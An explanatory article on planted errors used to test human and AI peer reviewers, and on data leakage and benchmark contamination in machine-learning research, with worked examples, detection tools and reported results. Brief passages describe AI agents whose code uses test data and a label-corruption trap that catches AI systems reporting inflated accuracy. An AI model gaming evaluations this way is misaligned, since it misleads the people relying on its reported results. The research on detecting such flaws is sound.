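# Common flaws in empirical machine-learning research and their use as planted errors

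## What is a planted error, and what makes a flaw suitable for one?

A planted error is a flaw that someone deliberately puts into a paper, an experiment plan or a program to test whether a reviewer will notice it. The reviewer can be a person or an AI system. Whoever plants the error keeps a record of the change and hides it from the reviewer, and whoever runs the test then checks the reviewer's report against that record. Natural errors are the ones that researchers make unintentionally. Reproducibility studies have documented many natural errors in machine learning, and people who plant errors often copy them.

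The exercise has become more pressing because AI systems now both write and judge research. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that went to full review at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, received an AI review, and that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines "AI scientist" systems, which go from hypothesis to experiment to finished paper, and notes that papers from such systems had already passed peer review at several venues. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) addresses alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers hope to hand part of that work to AI systems, but such a system might run its training jobs competently and still fail to detect that the experiment cannot support its claim.

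Natural errors are hard to use for testing reviewers because they rarely come with an agreed answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms. The two agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases, but they would have agreed roughly 80% of the time by chance, because raters called most criticisms correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a different correction, which handles lopsided ratings better and gives 0.82. But raw agreement fell to 59.9% on whether a correct criticism was significant, marginal or not worth making.

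Human reviewers also look for different things. In the same study, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the criticisms the first had made, so a reviewer who misses a colleague's point may have been looking for other problems. Reviewers disagree about which papers to accept, too. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021, each committee rejected about half of what the other had accepted.

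Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *FLAWS* why retracted papers are a poor source of known errors, even though somebody has already admitted the mistake. The notes that accompany withdrawn papers often fail to specify the error, and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work, can rest on misreadings. With a planted error, there is a record of what was changed and where before the review begins, though it doesn't establish whether the change matters.

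### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts customers' emails into complaints and everything else (a text classifier). It has 10,000 emails, each labeled correctly by hand. The program learns from 7,000 of them, the training data. The team uses another 1,000, the validation data, to choose between versions of the program, for instance to decide how long to train it. The team holds back the last 2,000, the test data or test set, and uses them only once, at the end, to estimate how the program will do on new emails.

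Training involves chance because the program starts from random values and meets the emails in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so the same seed gives the same run and a different seed gives a slightly different classifier. To show that the new program is good, the team compares it with a baseline, here an older and simpler classifier. The comparison needs a metric, a rule for turning the programs' answers into a score. The team picks accuracy, the share of emails sorted correctly. If it publishes the emails and the scoring rule so that other teams can test their programs the same way, the collection becomes a benchmark.

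Suppose the new classifier gets 1,820 of the 2,000 test emails right and the baseline gets 1,760. The paper reports 91% against 88% and claims that the new method recognises complaints in unseen emails more accurately than the old one. That claim depends on a difference of 60 emails, which a flaw in the study could explain. The training emails might include copies of test emails (leakage), or a language model inside the classifier might have been trained on web text that contained the test emails (contamination). The team might also have reported only the best result from many seeds, compared its method with an untuned baseline, or miscalculated the metric.

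### Where the flaw goes

One of these flaws can be planted by editing the finished paper. For example, where the paper describes how the team chose the length of training, an editor can change "validation data" to "test data". The experiments and scores stay the same, but the account of how the team got those scores no longer supports the claim. Xi and colleagues altered machine-learning papers in this way, and Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, did the same to psychology papers.

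Errors can also be planted in an experiment design, a plan that sets out the data, methods, metric and comparisons before any experiment is run. The reviewer has no results to examine for anything suspicious and must work out what the experiment could show. Ebadian and colleagues reconstructed such plans from published papers and made a flawed version of each. The plans are about 1,050 words long, and the typical alteration changes 2% of the text.

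A flaw planted in code or data may leave no trace in the paper's text. If someone deletes the line that removes duplicate emails before the team splits its collection, the paper can still state that the team removed duplicates, and the score may really go up when the program runs. A reviewer who sees only the paper has little evidence of the flaw. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological pitfalls in work by AI scientist systems. These pitfalls were not errors planted in code, but access to the code and the logs of the research process helped the model find them. It classified cases with 51% accuracy from the final paper alone and 74% when it could also read the code and logs.

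### Four conditions

To be a fair test, a planted flaw should weaken a claim that the study states, fit its surroundings, and be detectable from the material the reviewer is given. Experts should also agree that it is a flaw. If any of these conditions isn't met, failure to catch the flaw may be the planter's fault rather than the reviewer's.

The first condition is that a planted error should undermine one of the paper's claims. If the email paper gives its seed as 18 when the team used 17, the statement is false but doesn't affect the paper's conclusions. Tuning on the test data does affect them, because results on the 2,000 emails no longer measure performance on unseen cases. Xi and colleagues apply this condition by having a language model list a paper's main claims and then write an error against each. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, filter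 out edits that a reader could take for a typing mistake, such as a changed value that nothing later in the paper uses. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, include some of these small slips on purpose, as the mildest of three grades of severity. Missing a typo is a proofreading failure, which is less serious than accepting an unsupported claim. The original study need not be perfect. Ebadian and colleagues require only that the altered version be less sound on the point that the edit touches.

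A planted error fits its surroundings mostly by being consistent with them. If the methods section now describes tuning on test data but the appendix still mentions validation data, a reviewer can report the contradiction without understanding why tuning on test data is wrong. Xi and colleagues therefore allow one error to change several passages. They also discard edits whose wording signals that something is wrong. Ebadian and colleagues check their altered plans for unnatural prose.

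A planter can take this too far and remove every trace of the flaw, making it impossible to find. Ebadian and colleagues therefore require that a reader be able to detect the flaw without consulting the source paper. The difficult cases are omission errors, made by deleting information that a reader needs to judge the study. Litvak turned to deletions after AI systems found his first set of errors too easily. In the final set of 100, seven went undetected by every system he tried, and all seven were omissions. One altered paper was missing its original statements about preregistration (a public plan filed before the data come in) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this. That may be true, but many honest papers also lack such statements, so a reviewer who notices the gap still cannot tell the altered copy from an honest paper.

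The material supplied can also make the error too easy to find. A reviewer with web access might look up the original paper and compare the two versions, a risk that *Beyond Imitation* (2026) acknowledges for its own set of planted contradictions.

Some planted errors in otherwise careful work fail the last condition, expert agreement. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. A reviewer with perfect judgement would have reported the 33 and might well have scored 82.5%. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to compare the two plans blind, then showed them the intended flaw and asked whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. Experts who did not answer "valid" usually saw a real change in method but not a clear change for the worse, because it might be a legitimate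 alternative or a trade-off. Only one expert judged each item, so agreement here means that one expert agreed with the planter. Xi and colleagues did better on a smaller sample of 29 papers, where two annotators judged each error independently and never differed on whether it was valid.

### Scoring a reviewer

Two ratios describe how well a reviewer does. The first, the detection rate, also goes by the name of recall.

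detection rate = planted errors found ÷ planted errors present

precision = reported errors that are real ÷ all reported errors

A reported error that is not real is a false positive. For example, suppose ten papers each contain two planted errors, and together they also contain ten natural errors that nobody knows about. A reviewer reports 24 problems, of which 12 are planted errors, six are natural errors and six are false positives. The reviewer found 12 of the 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%, and 18 of the 24 reported problems were real, a precision of 75%.

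The person running the test can calculate only the first figure. The record confirms 12 of the 24 reports but can't show whether the rest are correct, and counting all of those as false positives would give a precision of 50%, which is too low. Nguyen and colleagues decline to estimate precision because, without an expert's help, nobody can tell whether a complaint about an unaltered passage identifies an error that was already there or one that doesn't exist. Collections of natural errors have the same problem. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 91 errors that authors had acknowledged in their own papers. Experts later found a mistake in a unit of measurement that was missing from the set, and the scoring would have counted any report of it as a false positive.

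Suppose a second reviewer objects to all 400 paragraphs. If the scoring checks only whether the reviewer pointed to the right place, this reviewer ranks first on detection, with a rate of 100%. But with at most one error in any paragraph, precision is 30/400, or 7.5%, and the authors have 370 groundless complaints to answer.

No real system goes so far, but volume does vary a great deal. Litvak ran his 100 planted errors past models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and past commercial services such as Reviewer3, between March and June 2026. Some of the results:

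| Reviewer | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Problems reported | Reports per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Systems that caught more errors tended to report more, though the two GPT-5.5 rows show that reporting more doesn't guarantee catching more. We don't know how many of the other reports were right, so, as Litvak writes, recall can now be measured but precision can't.

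Some test designers have made it harder for a reviewer to match a planted error by luck. Xi and colleagues let a reviewer submit at most ten excerpts and limit their length. Nguyen and colleagues require the reviewer's explanation to match the record, as well as the location. Neither measure shows how many of the remaining complaints are false. To measure that, designers also need to give the reviewer unaltered copies and have somebody judge whether each complaint about them is correct. Unaltered copies also expose lucky matches, because a reviewer who accuses every paper of tuning on its test data will match that flaw wherever it is planted but will make the same accusation against the unaltered copy.

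Zubeldia and colleagues used four versions of each paper, one clean and three altered. They define the false-positive rate as the share of a reviewer's complaints about clean copies that are clearly false, as judged by a panel of language models with mechanical checks for the mathematics and the numbers. The panel can also confirm a complaint or call it ambiguous, because a clean copy may still contain flaws. Most systems had rates below 10%. The rate should be read alongside the counts, because it can rise even when false complaints fall. When GPT-5.5 received longer instructions for the machine-learning papers, its false complaints fell from 12 to nine, but its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

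A reviewer can also keep this rate low by saying very little. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 with a one-sentence prompt had the lowest rate, 1.0%, and found 36.7% of the planted errors. On the machine-learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompt had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and found 11.1% of the planted errors.

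## How does leakage inflate a result?

Leakage lets information that would be unavailable in real use reach the model or its evaluation, which raises the score without improving performance on new cases.

Suppose the new email classifier is no better than the baseline and gets 88% of unseen emails right, but 500 of the 2,000 test emails also appear in the training data. If the classifier has memorised those 500, it gets all of them right, plus 88% of the other 1,500, which is 1,320. The total is 1,820, or 91%, the score in the team's paper. The older baseline is too simple to memorise individual emails and stays at 88%, so the duplicates account for the new classifier's whole advantage.

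### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types. Four of them arise when researchers fail to keep training and test data apart:

- **No test set.** The researchers score the model on the cases it learned from. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a list of affected research that Kapoor and Narayanan keep online, includes a 2001 review of family-relations studies in which all 15 papers had this flaw.
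- **Preprocessing before the split.** If complaints are rare, the email team might add copies of them so that the classifier has more to learn from. If it does this before splitting the collection, copies of one complaint can land on both sides.
- **Feature selection on all the data.** Features are the variables that a model uses to make its prediction. A team that keeps only the features most closely related to the outcome, and works this out with the test cases included, has used the test answers to build the model.
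- **Duplicates.** The collection contained repeated cases from the start, as in the example above.

A model can also use a feature that reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A doctor assessing a new patient wouldn't have that information, and if she did, she would have little need for the prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan don't subdivide this type of leakage, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject.

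The other three types concern test sets that do not represent the cases the claim is about. In temporal leakage, the model trains on data from after the events it has to predict, as when a model trained on data from 2010 forecasts a war in 2005. In the second type, training and test cases depend on each other. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but images of the same patients appeared in both sets. The last type is sampling bias. A study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so tested its model on an easier population than the one doctors see.

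Earlier writers did not count sampling bias as leakage, and in the autism study nothing passed from the test set into the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage because it has the same effect on the score. A reviewer who calls the flaw an unrepresentative test set rather than leakage has still found it, so anyone who plants such an error should accept either name.

### How common it is

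Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, in which other researchers had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. The 2022 preprint of the same survey gave a total of 329, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. By May 2024 the online list had grown to 648 papers, from 41 reviews in 30 fields.

None of these totals can be turned into a rate. Some of the reviews cover a whole literature and others a single paper. One review of attempts to predict court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers, which is almost a quarter of the 648. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound. Most of the reviewers had read only the papers, so they would have missed errors that appear only in the code.

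### A good score from random numbers

Feature selection can produce an excellent result even when the features carry no information about the classes. A standard textbook example has 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 features. The features are random and independent of the classes, so the true error rate of any classifier is 50%. The researcher picks the 100 features that correlate best with the class labels across all 50 cases, then tests a classifier that gives each case the class of the most similar case in the training data.

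With so few cases, she uses cross-validation instead of a single test set. She divides the cases into, say, five groups of ten, trains on four groups and tests on the fifth. She repeats this until each group has been tested on, then averages the errors. Over 50 simulations, the average error was 3%.

Random features can correlate with the labels by chance. Across 50 cases, this correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√50, or 0.14, and the best 100 of 5,000 features have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more. Each of these features separates the two classes slightly, and together they separate them almost completely. Cross-validation does not expose the problem because the held-out cases were also used to choose the features. In ten held-out cases, the chosen features had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels, when it should have been about zero.

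To correct the mistake, the researcher repeats the selection in every round, using only that round's 40 training cases. The correlations in the held-out cases then average about zero, and the estimated error returns to about 50%.

Stanford University's course notes, *K-fold cross-validation*, also give an error of 3% for a milder version with 200 people, 1,000 random gene measurements and the best 20 chosen in advance. That figure looks too low. Chance correlations are half as large with 200 people as with 50, and a rough calculation puts the apparent error nearer 20%. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) ran a comparable case with 200 samples, choosing 25 features from 10,000, and got an accuracy of 76%, or an error of 24%. The amount of inflation depends heavily on the number of cases and the number of features the researcher can choose from.

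### How much leakage adds on ordinary data

Two recent studies measured several kinds of leakage under the same conditions. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared 600 pairs of clean and leaky runs on eight datasets. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) ran a broader set of experiments on 2,047 datasets. Both used tabular data with two possible outcomes and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. One point in the table is 0.01 AUC.

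| Leak | Sharma: average change in AUC, in points | Roth: average change in AUC, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features with the test cases included | −0.01 | within 0.5 of zero |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 | – |
| Putting copies of test cases in the training data | +1.52 | varies with the model |
| Choosing features on all the data | +1.93 | near zero, but +1.8 with many features per case |
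| Replacing categories with average outcomes from all the data | +2.42 | – |
| Choosing among models by their test scores | – | +4.0 |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time | – | +2.3 |

Scaling puts features on a common range, for instance by subtracting each feature's average. Including the test cases in that average is leakage, but it barely changes the average and doesn't use the test answers. The leaks that matter most expose the test answers or put test cases in the training data.

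Replacing categories with their average outcomes can leak test labels into the features. Suppose the email team replaces each sender's address with the share of that sender's emails that are complaints. If a sender wrote two emails and one is in the test set, half of that share comes from the test email's own label. With *c* emails per sender, the label's weight is about 1/*c*. Sharma tested this on a category unrelated to the outcome. AUC rose by 5.87 points with about two cases per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with fifty.

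The same leak can also help one method more than another. In Sharma's experiments, duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can memorise individual cases, but only 0.65 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. When the leak came from feature selection, logistic regression gained more, about 2.5 points against 0.74 for random forests. A team that treats its new method and its baseline identically can therefore still produce a false difference between them.

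Averages of one or two points are small beside the textbook example, partly because several of Sharma's datasets were so easy that a model without leakage already scored above 0.98 and had almost no room to rise. On a harder dataset, a survey about extramarital affairs, replacing categories with average outcomes added 9.79 points. Roth found that choosing features on all the data made a difference mainly when there was more than one feature for every ten cases, and genetic studies often have far more features than cases.

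A planted error that counts as leakage isn't necessarily a serious flaw. Scaling the data before splitting it is easy to plant, and a reviewer who goes by the textbook will object to it, but an expert could reasonably answer that the paper's claim still holds.

### What happened to the civil-war predictions

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested how leakage had affected published conclusions about predicting civil war. Of the 124 papers they found on the subject, they kept the 12 that made such predictions, tested them on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models such as random forests clearly outperformed logistic regression. Those four, all in leading political-science journals, were the only papers in which Kapoor and Narayanan found errors.

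Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood incorrectly reused a dataset with values already filled in, and so did Wang. Kaufman and colleagues used features that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, the advantage over logistic regression in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

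A difference of 0.01 means little with data like these. In another of the 12 papers, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

Filling in missing values could invalidate results in three papers, though Sharma found it harmless, because its effect depends on the method. Sharma filled each gap with the feature's median, which does not depend on the outcome. More elaborate programs predict a missing value from the other columns. If the outcome is one of those columns, the value they supply for a country's income can carry information about whether war broke out there. A reviewer cannot tell which method was used if the methods section mentions only "imputation", the usual name for filling gaps.

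### Traces and checks

According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught the civil-war errors by reading the papers. Other cases leave more evidence in the paper. The table lists where each type of leakage tends to show and what would expose it.

| Type | Possible trace in the paper | Trace in the code or data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | No mention of held-out cases | The program scores the model on its training cases | Score it on new cases |
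| Preprocessing before the split | The order of the steps, if stated | A preparation step uses every row | Static analysis, then a corrected rerun |
| Feature selection on all the data | Selection comes before cross-validation | The selection step uses the test labels | Static analysis, or a rerun with shuffled labels |
| Duplicates | Often none | Identical or nearly identical rows on both sides | Duplicate search |
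| Illegitimate feature | The list of variables | One column predicts the outcome almost alone | A subject expert, then a rerun without it |
| Temporal leakage | The dates of the two sets | Training dates later than test dates | Split by date and rerun |
| Dependent cases | More images than patients | The same patient on both sides | Split by patient and rerun |
| Sampling bias | The exclusion rules | Missing groups or places | Test on the full population |

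Leakage can also show up as suspicious-looking results. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), which discusses training and test sets that contain the same people, lists signs such as unusually high accuracy, overly smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes. These are only hints, since a model can produce all three on an easy task without leakage.

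Yang and colleagues built a tool that detects leakage through static analysis, which means it examines code without running it. The tool follows each table of data through a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. Operations that treat every row separately are safe, so the tool looks for operations that combine rows, such as computing an average or selecting features, and reports leakage if they carry information from the test data into training. It also reports overlap between the training and test data, and cases where a programmer evaluates models repeatedly on the same data and has no fresh test set left.

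Yang and colleagues checked the tool on 100 notebooks that they had labelled by hand, of which it could process 94. Of the 41 problems it reported, 40 were real (a precision of 97.6%), but it found only 40 of the 59 problems present (a detection rate of 67.8%). After comparing their labels with the tool's results, they also corrected their own mistakes in seven notebooks.

They then ran it on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, and it reported leakage in 29.6% of them. The figure was 33.0% for course assignments and 16.2% for tutorials. The share of notebooks with badly inflated scores may be lower, because scaling was among the most common sources of preprocessing leakage, and both Sharma and Roth found that it hardly changes the result. Some notebooks may also have had a fresh test set kept elsewhere.

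The tool cannot detect a feature that gives away the answer or a split that ignores dates and patients, because doing so requires knowing what the columns mean. Roth mentions two successor tools from 2025. One, by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, reached 93% precision on notebooks, and the other, by Truong and colleagues, uses a language model to suggest corrections.

Other checks, such as the permutation test, need the data. In this test, someone shuffles the labels and reruns the whole procedure, including the preparation steps. No real relationship is left, so a score well above chance points to leakage. The textbook example would fail this test, but a drug that gives away the diagnosis would pass, because shuffling also destroys the drug's link with the outcome. *bioLeak* (2026) presents a software package that checks biomedical data with permutation tests, a duplicate search and a separate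 scan for features that give away the outcome. In its simulations, the permutation test reliably detected several forms of leakage at moderate sample sizes.

Luo and colleagues made a trap for AI scientist systems by corrupting the labels. In one version, they flipped 20% of the validation and test labels and left the training labels correct. A classifier that has learned the true rule perfectly will then score only 80% on the test set, so a system that reports significantly higher accuracy has probably used the test labels. The method requires control over the data before the experiment begins, so it suits tests of AI systems better than reviews of finished papers.

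A corrected rerun gives the most useful answer, because it shows how much of the claim still holds. It also takes the most work, because someone has to obtain the code and data, find and fix the error, and retrain the models. Peer reviewers rarely have time for this, even when the authors have shared everything.

### Leakage in code written by AI agents

AI agents can copy leakage from code written by people. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in several data-analysis programs written by agents, and gives examples from two systems, AIDE and CatDB, that tended to reproduce leaks found in programs on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. When Yang and colleagues ran their tool on notebooks from two popular Kaggle competitions, it reported preprocessing leakage in about 56% of them, among the most upvoted notebooks as well as the most recent.

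This is evidence that agents leak, but it doesn't show how often they do. The inspection behind *SemPipes* was admittedly superficial, with three code examples for each system. Most benchmarks for such agents do not publish the final programs, so outsiders can't tell whether leakage has affected the published scores.

*MLE-STAR* (2025), which describes another machine-learning agent, also reports that scripts written by language models may use test data when preparing the training data. Its designers added a checker, a language model that examines the data-preparation part of each script before it runs and rewrites that part if it finds a leak. A checker that receives only that part is unlikely to detect whether the agent later picks the best of many models by test score, which added four points of AUC in Roth's experiments.

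### Do checklists help?

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions. The authors must argue that the test data never influenced the training, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population the paper makes claims about. This gives reviewers specific statements to challenge on points the paper might otherwise have left out.

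Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on the four flawed civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in each. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they already knew the errors. The original authors did not, and might have answered in good faith that their training and test data were separate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a wrong answer could give reviewers false assurance, that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that authors and reviewers without machine-learning expertise may miss subtle leaks.

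REFORMS, a broader checklist that 19 researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan published in 2024, has 32 questions covering a machine-learning study from its goals to its limitations. Leakage is one topic among several. This checklist also depends on honest and informed answers. To find out whether either form reduces leakage, someone would have to compare how often leakage appears in the code of papers that used the form and of similar papers that didn't.

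## How does benchmark contamination differ from ordinary leakage?

In ordinary leakage, the researchers usually have both the training data and the test data. The email team could search its training emails for copies of test emails, remove them and train again. In benchmark contamination, the test data may have leaked into training data that the team cannot access. If the team's classifier contains a language model that another company trained on web text, that text may have included the test emails, even if the team split its own data perfectly.

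A research team can't fix benchmark contamination with a corrected rerun, because the company that trained the model may keep its training data secret and few people can afford to retrain a large language model. Every later study that uses the same model and benchmark has the same problem. Contamination checks also go out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark that is clean now may appear in a later web crawl.

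### What can leak

Exact copies are the simplest case of contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

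Paraphrases are harder to define. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even when the wording is different or the example poses a more general problem. By this definition, Olmo 3's data contained duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 75.9% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of code almost certainly contains such a function, and some people would call learning from it ordinary learning.

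A leaked answer can raise a model's score even if the question gives no clue to the answer. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 four-option programming tasks whose correct options were impossible to work out. He trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a chance level of 25%. Singh scaled down the effect of this extra training, so the size of the gain is specific to his setup, but the results show that a model can train on an answer and still get the question wrong.

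Later discussion of a benchmark can also give answers away. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. A forum post may explain the trick to a problem without quoting the problem itself.

Keeping the test set private doesn't prevent all contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private medical benchmark written from published case reports, which a model may already have been trained on. The paper also counts it as contamination when an AI agent finds answers on the web during the test, although this doesn't involve the training data.

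### How much contamination adds

Let *c* be the share of questions that are contaminated, *m* the model's accuracy on those questions and *a* its accuracy on the rest. Then:

observed accuracy = c·m + (1 − c)·a

Suppose a fifth of the questions are contaminated (c = 0.2), and the model gets all of those right (m = 1) and half of the others (a = 0.5). Its observed accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If the contaminated questions are as hard as the others, the model would have scored 50% without contamination, so contamination inflates the score by c × (m − a), or ten points. The duplicate emails in the leakage example fit the same formula, with c = 0.25, m = 1, a = 0.88 and a total of 91%.

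A reader of the paper sees only the 60%, which an uncontaminated model could also score. Even an estimate of *c* isn't enough without *m*. For the largest effect Singh reports, *m* was about 0.36 and *a* was 0.25, so contaminating a fifth of the questions would have added only about two points. Strong models also have less to gain, since a model that would score 95% without contamination can gain at most five points.

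The formula has a weakness, because contamination can also change *a*. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Anyone who compared the two halves would have found no difference and might have concluded that the score was sound. When duplicates made up only four in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on unexposed questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, though one of those was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance before and after training.

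### Tests for contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for text from the benchmark. A program looks in the training data for every run of, say, 13 consecutive words from each test question and reports any match. This check requires access to the data, can raise false alarms when a benchmark quotes a common source such as Wikipedia, and misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues took the duplicates they had found and applied filters that several AI developers have described. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

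A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can exclude any document that contains the code from their training data, and outsiders can ask a model to recite it. A model is very unlikely to guess the code, so a correct answer means that some text containing it was in the training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced the code from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. But the code also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, so these models may have seen it without seeing the questions. A model can also see the questions without the code, if somebody has copied only the questions.

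The question-order test works because a benchmark usually circulates as a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) divide the file into blocks of consecutive questions and compute the model's log probability for each block in the published order. They compare this with the average log probability over many shuffles of the questions within that block. If the published order's log probability exceeds the shuffled average across the blocks by more than chance would explain, the model has probably trained on the file.

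To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues put ten test sets into the training data of a small model, with between one and 100 copies of each. The test detected all seven sets with ten or more copies and none of the three with a single copy. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. The test misses paraphrases and copies in a different order. It can give false alarms if the published order isn't arbitrary, for instance if similar questions are grouped together. It also requires the model's log probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

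Researchers can avoid the training data by writing a new benchmark that matches the old one. The best-known example is GSM1k (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*), which imitates GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other people solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the writer's. Of the original 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after further checks and after the team matched the size of the answers to GSM8k's.

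The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Annotators shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. Models that assigned GSM8k's text a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The leading models of the time had little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely because these models could solve new problems, whether or not they had seen the old ones, than because their developers had filtered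 the data more carefully. A model with no gap may therefore still have seen the benchmark. Small gaps are also hard to interpret, because with sets of this size and accuracy around 70%, chance alone can produce a gap of three or four points.

### Qwen and the random rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, a program can award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 2025, researchers reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models. Either Qwen was good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training, or its training data had already included the problems.

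*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
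| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, which are newer. This is strong evidence of exposure, because nobody can reliably solve a problem with its last part missing. It suggests that *c* was at least about a half for this model on MATH-500, but doesn't show how much exposure inflated the score.

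Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination also explained the gains from random rewards by training Qwen on problems it could not have seen. They generated random arithmetic expressions with one to 20 steps and trained the model on those with five and ten. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards and collapsed with inverted ones. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were marginal.

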